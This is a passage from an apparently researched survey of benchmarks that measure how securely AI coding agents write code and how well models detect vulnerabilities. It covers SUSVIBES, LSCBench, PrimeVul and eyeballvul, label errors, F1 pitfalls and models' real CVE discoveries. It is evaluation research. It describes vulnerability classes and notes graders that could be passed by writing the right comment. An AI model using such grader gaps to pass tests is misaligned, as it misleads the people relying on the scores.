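The researchers then generated 40 new scenarios at three levels of difficulty, with one, about three and about five endpoints. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best model they tested, wrote working code for 83% of the tasks and working, secure code for 36%. On the ten hardest scenarios, it still wrote working code for 83% of the tasks, but working, secure code for only 25%. Larger applications gave the model more places to introduce a flaw but weren't much harder to write.

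A new scenario costs under four dollars and takes about 15 minutes of human checking, while an expert needs three hours to write one. Benchmark makers can therefore replace scenarios that have leaked into training data.

### Adding code to real projects

BaxBench's applications average fewer than two endpoints each, and most programmers spend their time changing existing software. SecRepoBench, A.S.E, SecureAgentBench and SUSVIBES, all from 2025, are closer to that work.

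SecRepoBench takes its tasks from open-source repositories and bases its security tests on real vulnerabilities in them. A.S.E has 120 tasks, gives the model context from projects with a documented CVE, and asks for short pieces of code, averaging 36 lines. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) cite A.S.E and CyberSecEval when they object that static analysis matches patterns in the code and doesn't observe what the program does.

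*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues), formerly called SecureAgentBench, goes back to the point where a human developer introduced a vulnerability and gives an agent the same job. Its 105 tasks in C and C++ require edits to several files of a large repository. The grader runs functional tests, repeats the known attack, and uses static analysis to look for other weaknesses. The best of five agents produced correct and secure code for 23.8% of the tasks.

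SUSVIBES has the most follow-up results. Its name refers to vibe coding, in which a person describes what the software should do and accepts the agent's code mostly without reading it. SUSVIBES gives the agent a real project and a request for a new feature, then runs functional and security tests on the result (*Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, 2025). A developer on the original project had introduced a vulnerability when adding the same feature. The first release had 200 tasks from 108 projects, which average 160,000 lines according to the research group's code page (LeiLiLab, *SusVibes*). Later versions have 186 tasks.

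In the 2026 version of *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, 57% of the solutions from one agent using Claude 4 Sonnet worked, but only 11.8% were also secure, so 79% of the working solutions were vulnerable. Newer models improved faster at writing working code than at making it secure. Gemini 3 Pro solved more than twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the share of its working code that was secure was 1.3 times as large.

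The software a model runs in also affects its scores, and in one comparison it changed function much more than security. Endor Labs, a security company, publishes the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, a ranking based on SUSVIBES. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% for function and 24.0% for security on it when run inside the coding tool Cursor. Inside OpenAI's Codex, the same model scored 62.6% for function and 22.4% for security.

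In June, Endor Labs added Claude Fable 5, at 59.8% and 19.0%. Hyrax (2026), another company, reported this result but described the task as fixing a known vulnerability. SUSVIBES agents actually receive an ordinary feature request and no warning. Failing to fix a flaw they had been told about would be a more serious problem.

SUSVIBES also has some weak tests. Wu and colleagues found one that checks whether the code calls a particular protective function, so a safe solution that used another method would fail. The benchmark's makers had already revised some tests to reduce this problem.

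### LSCBench

Wu and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore and Alibaba, published LSCBench in October 2026. It starts from 150 real vulnerabilities, including 115 from public CVE records and 35 that security experts rebuilt from flaws in their own companies' Java code. For each vulnerability, the researchers removed code from the project at three scopes to create 450 tasks in total.

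| Scope | What the agent must write | Average lines removed | Median lines removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | The functions that held the vulnerability | 155 | 94 |
| File | The files that held it | 1,782 | 480 |
| Repository | The whole project if it is small, otherwise part of the code around those files | 4,120 | 2,480 |

Even the function tasks are much bigger than those in CWEval. Only the repository tasks are whole-application tasks in the sense used here, though in nine of the 150 scenarios they cover just the vulnerable files.

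The agent being tested gets a specification of what the code must do, with no mention of security. A language model, Qwen3.8-Max, wrote the specifications without access to the repair. A second agent and five experts then checked that every sentence was true of both the vulnerable and the repaired program. The agent being tested can build and run the project, but it has no access to the internet or to the functional and security tests.

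Before accepting a task, the researchers also tried the grader on code whose correct results they already knew. The repaired program had to pass both sets of tests, and the project with the code still missing had to fail both. They also pasted the repair into the vulnerable program as comments, which don't affect how it runs, and this version had to fail the security tests. Some tests in the public collection they started from only searched the source code for certain words, so an agent could have passed them by writing the right comment.

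| Agent | Works (%) | Works and is secure (%) | Secure share of working code (%) | Secure at all three scopes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1 | 24.7 | 27.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 8.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1 | 21.3 | 24.5 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6 | 18.0 | 24.5 | 6.7 |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3 | 16.4 | 18.0 | 2.0 |

Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.6-Sol by two tasks out of 450, which is effectively a tie. Kimi-K3 has the highest share of working code and the lowest share of secure code, so a company that chose an agent only by whether its code works could pick the least secure of the six. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max wrote the specifications and helped write the tests, but its third place does not suggest that this gave it an advantage.

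The results in the last column are better than they look. Wu and colleagues conclude that securing a vulnerability at one scope rarely carries over to the other two, but Claude Fable 5 secured 33 scenarios at function scope and 18 of those, more than half, at both other scopes as well. Its results were inconsistent across scopes, but if success at one scope were unrelated to success at another, it would have secured only about two scenarios at all three.

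Larger scopes didn't clearly make security worse. From function to repository scope, GPT-5.6-Sol's functional-and-secure rate rose from 20.0% to 30.7%, even though less of its code worked. The rate rose slightly for two other agents. It fell for three, largely because more of their code failed the functional tests. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to recreate the old, vulnerable design, while an agent writing the whole module can choose a better design. Copilot's tendency to continue in the style of the surrounding file is consistent with this explanation.

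Memorised code can also lower a score on these tests, although contamination usually raises scores. In an audit of 120 failures, experts found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. That code passes the functional tests but fails the security tests.

### Local checks and unstated rules

The results differ greatly by type of weakness. These figures combine all six agents and all three scopes.

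| Weakness family | Scenarios | Works and is secure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 34.3 |
| Path and file handling | 24 | 24.3 |
| Injection | 40 | 23.9 |
| Deserialization | 7 | 19.0 |
| Access control | 24 | 18.3 |
| Input validation and limits | 16 | 14.6 |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | 2.4 |
| Information exposure | 8 | 0.7 |

The 0.7% is one success in 144 attempts. Server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes the server fetch something for them, had three successes in 126. Some families have only seven or eight scenarios, so the order in the middle of the table could easily change, but the gap between top and bottom is too wide to be due to chance.

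Memory safety often depends on a check right beside the code it protects. In one task, the agent had to write a loop that follows references from one image to another. Five of the six agents wrote the loop to stop when the list of references was empty, the check the original code lacked. This case does not appear in Qwen3.8-Max's working notes, but a careful programmer would write the loop that way anyway.

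The models did worse on SQL injection than on memory safety, with only 19.4% of attempts both working and secure. All these models presumably know about parameterised queries, but real SQL injection flaws may be harder than textbook examples because a placeholder can stand for a value but not for something like a column name.

A careful agent can still miss the danger in deserialization, which means turning stored text back into live objects in a program. One task, for example, was to rebuild a Java service that imports settings from an uploaded archive of YAML files. YAML is a text format for settings, and a YAML file can include a tag that names a type of object to create. By default, the library in this project creates whatever the tag names, so a malicious file can make the server write to its own disk or contact an outside machine.

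The specification required the service to parse each file as YAML but didn't say how. Kimi-K3 used the default parser, then wrote 33 checks of its own, which uncovered a real bug in how the service handled damaged archives. All 33 checks used harmless input, and the final version passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's safe mode, which rejects unsafe tags, and passed every test. Using safe mode took no extra work, but the agent had to consider who might upload the file.

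The tasks at the bottom of the table require the agent to infer a rule that appears nowhere in the code. One task removed nine lines that define two settings, a signing key and its password. The program prints its settings in reports that users often publish, so a correct repair keeps these two out of the reports. All six agents copied the convention of the neighbouring settings, and the password appeared in the output. Claude Fable 5 confirmed that the settings were printed and treated that as correct.

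### What one added sentence changes

Wu and colleagues reran four agents on all 450 tasks after adding one sentence to the request, an instruction to write code that met the functional requirements and was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Agent | Works: before → after (%) | Works and is secure: before → after (%) | Secure share of working code: before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
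| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1 → 87.6 | 24.7 → 46.2 | 28 → 53 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1 → 87.6 | 21.3 → 38.2 | 25 → 44 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3 → 91.8 | 22.0 → 37.6 | 25 → 41 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6 → 70.4 | 18.0 → 19.1 | 25 → 27 |

Without the reminder, 401 of GPT-5.6-Sol's 450 programs worked, and 111 of those (28%) were secure. With the reminder, 394 worked, and 208 of those (53%) were secure. The number of working but insecure programs fell from 290 to 186.

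The added sentence contains no information about how to write secure code, so the 97 extra successes must come from knowledge GPT-5.6-Sol already had but hadn't used. Each agent attempted each task only once per condition, but chance can't plausibly explain a gain of more than 20 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained almost nothing, so either it had little unused knowledge of secure coding or the reminder did little to make it use that knowledge.

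The 186 programs that stayed insecure are harder to explain. Wu and colleagues take them as a sign that models lack secure-coding knowledge. That may be true of some of the programs, but a general reminder doesn't tell the agent where to look. GPT-5.6-Sol's knowledge surely includes the rule that a program shouldn't publish passwords, but the agent could still miss that one of two ordinary-looking settings is a password that will end up in a public report. Information exposure and server-side request forgery stayed near the bottom even with the reminder.

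Naming the weakness helps to separate the two explanations. If an agent still fails after being told exactly what to avoid, it probably can't write the code securely. The existing results conflict. In Farinha's run of BaxBench, naming the weaknesses raised the secure share of Opus 4.5's working programs from 65% to 85%, which suggests that the model's main problem was failing to notice them. On SUSVIBES, Zhao reports that hints about the type of weakness raised security scores by only about three points and lowered functional scores by up to seven. Those agents were older and the projects much larger, and the name of a weakness may be little help in 160,000 lines of code. Wu and colleagues tested only the general reminder, so LSCBench results can't yet separate the two explanations.

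A training experiment gives some support to the idea that models have security knowledge they don't use. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the much smaller Qwen 3.5 35B on SUSVIBES tasks for which both had written working code. The smaller model was less than half as likely to plan or test for the relevant danger. They then trained the smaller model in two stages. The first stage used examples of secure coding, planning and testing. In one version of the second stage, a copy of the model received hints about each task's weakness, and the training pushed the model without hints towards what the copy would have written.

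The full training method raised the functional-and-secure rate by 11.5 points on SUSVIBES tasks whose weakness types did not appear in training, and by 7.1 points on such tasks in BaxBench. A model that had only memorised a list of defences probably wouldn't improve on these tasks, so the trained model seems to have learned to look for security risks. However, the first stage may also have taught it some new techniques. The self-taught version also wrote less working code on the benchmarks used for training.

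### The Checkmarx-funded study

A study from July 2026 complicates both explanations. Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, an independent research organisation, carried it out, and Checkmarx, which sells code-security products, paid for it. Kabanov tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on SUSVIBES and CyberSecEval. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the models produced working code for 83% to 95% of 200 tasks, and that 24% to 36% of the answers were both working and secure. The download page for Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* gives the same range as the share of *working* code that was secure. Either way, the results are a little better than LSCBench's.

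Kabanov's general security reminder added one to eight points on the SUSVIBES tasks, a much smaller gain than the reminder in LSCBench produced. It isn't clear why, because the models, the tasks and presumably the wording all differed. Telling the models to reason harder didn't improve security and halved the number of working solutions.

Requiring the models to write a threat model first (a list of who might attack the program and how) helped more, with 43% to 49% of the results both working and secure. Adding a separate security review afterwards raised that to between 47% and 56%, but the two steps together used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone.

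In several cases that Kabanov audited, a model's plan described the exact defence the code needed, but the model then wrote the vulnerable version. The defence was already in the plan, so neither missing knowledge nor an inability to recall it unprompted explains the failure. Checkmarx calls this an "execution gap". Lagonsin gives no count of such cases, so they may be rare. Checkmarx also profits when companies worry about generated code, although it says The Weather Report had full control of the design and conclusions.

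### How far the LSCBench scores reach

Every LSCBench task contains a place where a real developer made a mistake, and for the public CVE records Wu and colleagues chose hard cases. They ranked 536 suitable vulnerabilities by the size of the repair and of the project, took the hardest in each language, 226 in all, and made the final selection from those. The 25.1% figure therefore doesn't mean that three-quarters of the code agents write is insecure, and the 40% figure for Copilot needs the same caution.

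The original developers' code also can't serve as a human baseline. A scenario was included only if that code failed the security tests, so the developers would score zero. A fair baseline would need programmers who work from the same specifications and haven't seen the project before.

Some tasks may also require something the agent couldn't reasonably know. Farinha argues that a low score mixes two failures, being unable to build a protection and not guessing that someone wanted it. In the password task, for example, the section with the key and the password appears in the program's reports, according to the specification, and an agent could fairly read that as an instruction to print both. In another task, the repair sensibly limited a server that fetches files for its users to one folder, but nothing in the specification ruled out access to more folders.

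The objection is strongest if the score is meant to measure ability. It is weaker if the score is meant to show what happens when someone asks for a feature without mentioning security, since that person gets the vulnerable program whether or not the request was a fair test. Failing the YAML task is harder to excuse for either purpose, because no sensible user wants an uploaded settings file to control the server, and two agents avoided the problem without being told.

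The 25.1% result may already be out of date, because developers have released stronger models since these tests. BaxBench's best score rose from 35% to about 60% within roughly a year, even if part of that rise comes from leaving out resource exhaustion. Because LSCBench's tasks are now public, future models may train on the repairs as well as the original mistakes. A sudden jump in LSCBench scores would be stronger evidence of improvement if the same model also did well on vulnerabilities discovered after its training ended.

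## Vulnerability-detection datasets

Vulnerability-detection datasets test whether a model can tell if code written by someone else contains a vulnerability, whereas secure-coding tests evaluate the code a model writes. The model usually judges one function at a time. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on machine-learning detectors from leading conferences and journals and found that 88% used this form of the task. A script can mark the answers, and the public histories of software projects supply enough functions for very large datasets. For several years, however, these datasets produced scores that were far too high.

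### Labels from repair commits

A commit is a saved set of changes to a project's code. When developers repair a vulnerability, the commit shows each changed function before and after the repair. Dataset makers collect these commits and label the old version of every changed function "vulnerable". They label the new versions and the unchanged functions "safe".

Devign (2019) contains 27,318 C functions from the video software FFmpeg and the computer emulator QEMU. To build it, researchers searched commit messages for security-related words and had people check the matches. BigVul (2020) and DiverseVul (2023) rely more on public vulnerability records and cover many more projects.

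All three datasets are labeled on the assumption that every function a repair commit changed was vulnerable. If the repair of a buffer overflow adds the buffer's size to a function's inputs, the developer also has to edit every function that calls it, and all those callers are labeled vulnerable too. Some commits also tidy up spacing or comments in unrelated functions, which then get the same label.

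Two groups checked how often functions labeled "vulnerable" actually are. Risse and colleagues read 100 of these functions from each dataset. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, read 50 from Devign and took the label-accuracy figures for BigVul and DiverseVul from an earlier check. They also built a replacement dataset called PrimeVul.

| Dataset | Share of functions labelled vulnerable | "Vulnerable" labels that are right, Ding and colleagues | The same, Risse and colleagues | Vulnerable test functions copied in the training data |
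|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 48% | 24% | 47% | 0.6% |
| BigVul | 4.5% | 25% | 39% | 12.7% |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 60% | 65% | 3.3% |
| PrimeVul | 3.0% | 86–92% | – | 0% |

In both checks of Devign, more than half of the "vulnerable" labels were wrong. The results differ by more than chance would explain, probably because Ding and colleagues did not count a function as vulnerable if the flaw was spread over several functions. Risse and colleagues traced about half of the errors to commits that the keyword search had wrongly identified as security fixes.

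Random label errors should lower a detector's score because the detector can't predict them, but errors that follow a pattern can raise it. A detector can learn what tends to change in a repair commit without learning what makes code unsafe. Risse and colleagues tested for such shortcuts by training a simple classifier only on how often each word occurs in a function. Word counts don't record whether a length check comes before or after the copy it should protect. The classifier still reached an F1 score of 86% on BigVul and 62% on Devign, compared with 96% and 68% for the best published detectors. Training and testing took half an hour on a laptop. On DiverseVul, the classifier scored only 11%, compared with 48%. The experiment shows that a detector can score high on BigVul or Devign without finding vulnerabilities, though it doesn't prove that the published detectors use the same shortcuts.

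### Copies and random splits

Researchers train a detector on one part of a dataset and measure its score on another. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set also appear, word for word, in its training set. A program that memorised the training set and flagged only exact copies would have a recall of 12.7%. If all the copies had the right label, it would raise no false alarms, and its F1 would be 2 × 0.127 / 1.127, or 23%. All five open models scored lower than that on PrimeVul after ordinary training on it, though some variants with adjusted training reached 24%.

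Splitting the functions at random also leaks answers in less obvious ways. Developers often fix the same mistake in several nearly identical functions with one commit, and a random split can put some of these functions in the training set and others in the test set. It can also train a detector on the repaired version of a function and test it on the older, vulnerable one. In practice, a detector has to judge new code after learning only from older code.

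### F1 when vulnerabilities are rare

F1 scores also depend on how common vulnerabilities are in the test set. Take a detector that finds 80% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and run it on two sets of 10,000 functions:

| | Half are vulnerable | 1% are vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions | 5,000 | 100 |
| Found | 4,000 | 80 |
| Missed | 1,000 | 20 |
| False alarms | 250 | 495 |
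| Precision | 94% | 14% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.24 |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but in the second a developer would have to read 575 alarms to find 80 flaws. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the functions is vulnerable, and the detector has recall $r$ and flags a share $f$ of the safe functions, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi r}{\pi(1+r) + (1-\pi)f}$$

A difference between a Devign score and a BigVul score reflects the datasets' different shares of vulnerable functions as well as the quality of the detectors. A respectable F1 can also be reached without telling vulnerable functions from safe ones. *AEGIS* (2026) points out that labelling every function vulnerable gives an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced set.

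Accuracy misleads in the opposite direction when vulnerabilities are rare. On the set where 1% of examples are vulnerable, a detector that labels everything safe is 99% accurate.

### PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues merged the commits from BigVul, DiverseVul and two similar collections. They left out Devign because so many of its commits were unrelated to security. They removed spaces and line breaks so that reformatted copies would match, then deleted the duplicates.

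They then kept a "vulnerable" label only if the function was the only one the repair commit changed, or if the entry in NIST's vulnerability database named the function. Naming the function's file was also enough if the commit changed nothing else in that file. This left 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions. The oldest 80% went into the training set and the newest 10% into the test set, and functions from the same commit stayed in the same set.

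StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter model for code, had done well on BigVul:

| StarCoder2 trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 96.2% | 68.3% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 97.1% | 3.1% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 97.0% | 18.1% |

The drop from 68% to 18% is a fairer comparison than the usually quoted drop to 3%, because the model that scored 18% was trained on PrimeVul's own labels. Some of the fall comes from PrimeVul's lower share of vulnerable functions, which would have reduced StarCoder2's F1 to about 56% even if its recall and false-alarm rate had stayed as they were on BigVul. The rest presumably comes from the cleaner labels, the removal of duplicates and the split by date. Ding and colleagues changed all of these at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

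StarCoder2's accuracy rose slightly while its F1 score fell sharply. Labeling every function in PrimeVul's test set as safe would give 97.3% accuracy, higher than any of the five open models achieved.

Ding and colleagues also propose a score closer to a developer's needs, the share of vulnerabilities a detector misses when it may wrongly flag at most 0.5% of safe functions. After training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 missed 90% of the vulnerable functions in the test set under this limit, finding 72 of 695 while raising up to 126 false alarms. In experiments with another model, giving vulnerable functions more weight in training or training the model to represent vulnerable and safe functions differently barely helped.

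These results are for models from 2024 and earlier, but the datasets are still in use. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) uses PrimeVul as the common test for comparing detection systems. *DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté and colleagues, 2025), a set of security tests from Microsoft, includes one detection task from Devign and another from a collection called CodeXGLUE. CodeXGLUE's detection data is repackaged from Devign, and both tasks draw on 27,318 functions, so the benchmark's overall average seems to count the same flawed dataset twice.

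### The same function before and after its repair

PrimeVul also has 5,480 pairs, each made of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. The two versions share at least 80% of their text. A model sees one version at a time and gets credit only if it flags the vulnerable one and clears the repaired one. GPT-4 did this for 5% of the test pairs when Ding and colleagues gave it two examples and for 13% when they asked it to reason step by step, compared with 23% for random guessing.

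Ding and colleagues are too harsh in concluding that GPT-4 could not beat guessing. When GPT-4 reasoned before answering, it labelled both the vulnerable and the repaired version correctly in 73 of the 564 pairs, and labelled both wrongly in 47. Random guessing would produce about as many of each, so the difference of 26 suggests that GPT-4 had some ability to tell vulnerable code from repaired code. It scored below random guessing mainly because it usually gave both versions the same answer.

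Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, build this correction into their scoring. Suppose a model flags every function with probability $p$, whatever the code. It gets a pair right with probability $p(1-p)$ and backwards with the same probability, so subtracting one rate from the other leaves zero. They call the difference the net score. These are some of their results on 1,000 pairs from PrimeVul and other sources, with a last row for a hypothetical model that flags everything:

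| Result (%) | Pair correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Backwards | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4 | 53.0 | 17.9 | 3.7 | 21.7 | 66.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 53.3 | 27.1 | 1.9 | 15.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.7 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 11.2 | 9.5 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 9.2 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 10.2 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 52.4 |
| Flags everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66.7 |

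GPT-5.2 has the best F1 in the table, half a point above the model that flags everything. F1 here mostly reflects how readily a model flags code. Across seven models and six sets of pairs, it correlated strongly with how often a model flagged both versions in a pair (rank correlation 0.86) and almost not at all with how many pairs the model got right (0.16).

On PrimeVul's own pairs, Claude Opus 4.8 got 9% right, GPT-5.2 8% and Grok 4.3 18%. Qwen3 8B, a small model that anyone can download, got 17%. It beat Opus on four of the six sets but got many more pairs backwards. None of these scores is much better than GPT-4's 13% in 2024, although models improved a great deal at most other programming tasks over that time. The researchers used only one prompt, so other instructions might have helped. Stronger models have also come out since.

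Models may perform poorly because the text of a function doesn't contain enough information to show whether it is vulnerable. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested this explanation on open models by training a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. For pairs of nearly equal length, the classifier ranked the vulnerable version as more suspicious 78% of the time. The models' own answers scored 50% to 57% on all pairs. So the activations contained usable information that the answers did not reflect. However, the classifier was close to chance on pairs whose repair removed code, so it may have learned only to recognise the kind of code that repairs add.

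In a simpler version of the task, the model sees both functions together and picks the safer one. On *TOSSS* (2026), which uses this format, 14 models scored between 48% and 89%, where guessing would score 50%. A model might do very well on *TOSSS* by always choosing the longer function. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's collection, the repaired version was longer in 87.5% of pairs, because repairs usually add a check, and the same may hold for *TOSSS*, which also takes its pairs from security fixes.

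### What a single function leaves out

Risse and colleagues raise the more basic objection that it is often impossible to tell whether a function is vulnerable by looking at that function alone. One of their examples is a function from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, that divides data into equal parts. It calculates `input_size % num_splits`, which crashes the program if `num_splits`, the number of parts, is zero. Whether this is a vulnerability depends on the code that calls the function. If every caller rejects zero, nobody can trigger the crash.

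To find out how common such cases are, two security researchers spent more than 150 hours on the 300 functions in the label check. They confirmed that 151 were vulnerable, but found that establishing this required information from outside the function in every case. Most of that information was about what another function returns or what values the caller can pass in.

Researchers took 90 functions labeled "safe" and, for each one, tried to invent a program in which it would be dangerous. They succeeded for 82.

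The first result is strong, at least for C code of this kind. The two researchers worked independently and agreed on 98% of these judgements, and they found no exceptions in a sample of 151, which suggests there are very few in the datasets as a whole. The second result is weaker than it looks, because almost any C function is unsafe if a caller passes it an invalid pointer. Experienced reviewers still find some of these functions more suspicious than others. A missing check is evidence of a vulnerability, so a good detector could do better than chance on single functions, though its answers wouldn't be certain.

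Missing context also can't fully explain the low scores on pairs. When a repair adds a check for zero, a model could get the pair right without seeing the callers if it flagged functions that lack such a check and cleared those that have one. The models in Cichoń and Dmitruk's study usually classified both versions the same way. Some repairs are harder to recognise, and nobody measured how well people do on these pairs.

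*Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) addresses this objection by testing 13 models on 400 pairs with the missing context supplied. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest, classified about 67% of the functions correctly, and smaller models about 60%. The paper concludes that earlier tests underestimated language models by withholding context. That seems right, but 67% is still modest when random guessing would get 50%. DeepSeek-R1's F1 was 0.6, lower than the 0.67 a model would get on a balanced set by flagging every function, which is another reason to distrust F1 here.

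The kind of context a model is given matters more than the amount. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) reports that simply adding surrounding code to the prompt does not solve the problem. It also notes that PrimeVul's creators tried to exclude fixes that changed several functions. This made the labels more accurate but also removed many of the vulnerabilities that depend most on context.

*VulTriage* (2026), which gives the model selected extra information about each function, got 147 of PrimeVul's 435 released test pairs right (34%), but still flagged 54% of the repaired functions as vulnerable. The released test set is smaller than the one in the original PrimeVul paper. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a more elaborate 2026 system by Wang and Huang, which first infers what the code is supposed to do and then looks for violations. It got 64% of the same pairs right. Unless its models had memorized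 the repairs, which have been public for years, models can classify most of these pairs correctly with the right preparation.

Another response is to ask the model for the conditions under which a function would be vulnerable, as *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) does. For the TensorFlow example, a good answer would be "if a caller can pass zero". A reviewer can then check the condition against the rest of the program. The researchers measure how many findings someone has to examine, on average, before confirming one known vulnerability, which expresses the workload in terms a development team can understand.

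### Searching whole repositories

A benchmark can also give the model a whole codebase to search instead of supplying the relevant context. The best-known early example is eyeballvul, which Timothee Chauvin released in 2024. Each item is a past version of an open-source project, paired with a list of the published vulnerabilities in that version. The model reads the code without hints about where to look and lists the vulnerabilities it suspects. A second language model compares this list with the published one, and the matches determine precision and recall. By July 2024, the benchmark contained more than 24,000 vulnerabilities from over 5,000 repositories, and it was updated weekly so that new models could be tested on vulnerabilities published after their training.

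*VulnGym* (2026) uses 184 security advisories from 23 repositories, and people have checked almost all of its 408 entries. Agents must report the affected files and lines. Separate tasks give them part of the answer, which helps show whether an agent failed because it couldn't find the flaw or because it couldn't explain it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* similarly gives agents no hint, the type of weakness, or both the type and the report's title.

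*N-Day-Bench*, by the developer mufeedvh, adds new cases every month to limit contamination. The model can run 24 commands to explore a project as it stood just before a vulnerability was fixed. In an online discussion of the benchmark, one reader asked for cases without any vulnerability, because without them it is hard to tell a model that detects vulnerabilities well from one that always reports one.

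*DREA* (2026) deals with this by applying the paired test to whole repositories, with 100 vulnerable versions and their 100 repaired counterparts. A model can correctly flag code as vulnerable but cite the wrong flaw, so a language-model judge also assesses the reasoning behind each correct alarm. Two security researchers labelled 50 cases to check the judge. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) instead uses 26 deliberately vulnerable Python projects and includes harmless code that looks dangerous, to identify tools that raise alarms too easily.

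*VulContextBench* (2026) records what agents read while deciding whether a commit introduces a vulnerability. Agents must also cite the code that supports their verdict. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, usually opened the relevant code but left much of it out of the evidence they cited. They may not have recognised its importance, or they may have recognised it but written an incomplete report. In the first case, better search tools wouldn't help much.

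Scores can be much higher on small programs with planted flaws. Appen's *Security Benchmark* uses 41 of the web projects from the security company XBOW. Two experts searched each project independently, and a third settled their disagreements and looked for flaws both had missed. Of the 141 vulnerabilities they confirmed, Claude Opus 4.8 found 62%, the highest recall of 21 models. The same model got only 9% of PrimeVul's pairs right. These results don't conflict, because recall doesn't count false alarms, while a PrimeVul pair is marked wrong if the model flags the repaired function.

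### Reports that match no record

A CVE record exists only if someone has found a flaw and published it. Eyeballvul counts a model's report as a false alarm if it matches no record, even though the report could describe a real flaw that nobody has recorded yet.

Suppose a project version has five recorded vulnerabilities and a model submits ten reports, two of which match. Its precision is 20%, its recall 40% and its F1 0.27. Now suppose that three of the other eight reports describe real, unrecorded flaws. The model has then found five of eight known flaws, so its precision is 50%, its recall 63% and its F1 0.56. The incomplete records therefore cut its F1 by more than half. Even the 63% recall may be too high, because the project could contain more flaws that neither people nor the model have found.

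Scoring models by matching their reports to recorded vulnerabilities can distort comparisons between them. A model that finds unusual flaws will seem to raise more false alarms than one that rediscovers the kinds people usually report. A lenient judge can also inflate a model's score by accepting a vague report, such as "possible overflow in the image parser", as a match for a specific record.

Unrecorded flaws can remain in code even after a strong model has searched it. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Anthropic's Claude Mythos found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms, according to Fort. A system from Fort's own company, AISLE, then found six more flaws that received CVE numbers, including the oldest anyone had found in curl. Fort has an obvious interest in the comparison, but the six CVE records exist regardless. A benchmark built from the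 CVE list before AISLE's search would have marked all six reports wrong.

The fairest remedy is to have people examine a sample of the unmatched reports. This is slow and expensive, but it would also show why tools raise false alarms. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for mostly publishing totals and rarely sorting false alarms by cause. Running the reported attack is cheaper where possible. Risse and colleagues suggest having detectors produce a test that triggers the flaw, because a working attack shows that the flaw is real whether or not a CVE record exists.

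### Scores and discoveries in real software

Language models have found quite a few vulnerabilities, despite their low scores on pairs. According to Vidoc Security's *llms became dangerously good for cybersecurity*, OpenAI's o3 discovered CVE-2025-37899, a flaw in the Linux kernel, without tools or agent software. In *Vulnhalla*, Kosman (2025) used a language model to sort through the alarms of the static-analysis tool CodeQL and, in two days and for less than $80, found new vulnerabilities in projects including Linux, FFmpeg and Redis. Claude Mythos found flaws in the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD in 2026.

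Part of the explanation is that a search for new flaws needs only one success. Suppose a model notices a certain flaw in 5% of its attempts. The chance that it notices the flaw at least once in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Cichoń and Dmitruk asked each question three times and took the majority answer, so the same model would almost always miss the flaw in their test. Repeated attempts also produce many false alarms, but these do little harm if a program can check each report by trying to trigger the flaw. A developer who has to read every alarm benefits much less from such a model.

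The newest models may also be much better than those in the published tests. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports an attempt to repeat two of Mythos's discoveries with three leading models and two open ones. All five were given the right file, but none found either flaw without extremely revealing hints. *Are Mythos’ Cyber Capabilities Overstated?*, a forum post on the dispute, adds that the models mostly failed even when the researchers pointed to the right function. Two flaws are a small sample, and choosing flaws that Mythos had already found favours Mythos. Fort claims that cheaper models can match Mythos when developers tune them for the task and give them good supporting software. Semgrep's results don't rule this out, because Semgrep did not test AISLE's system.

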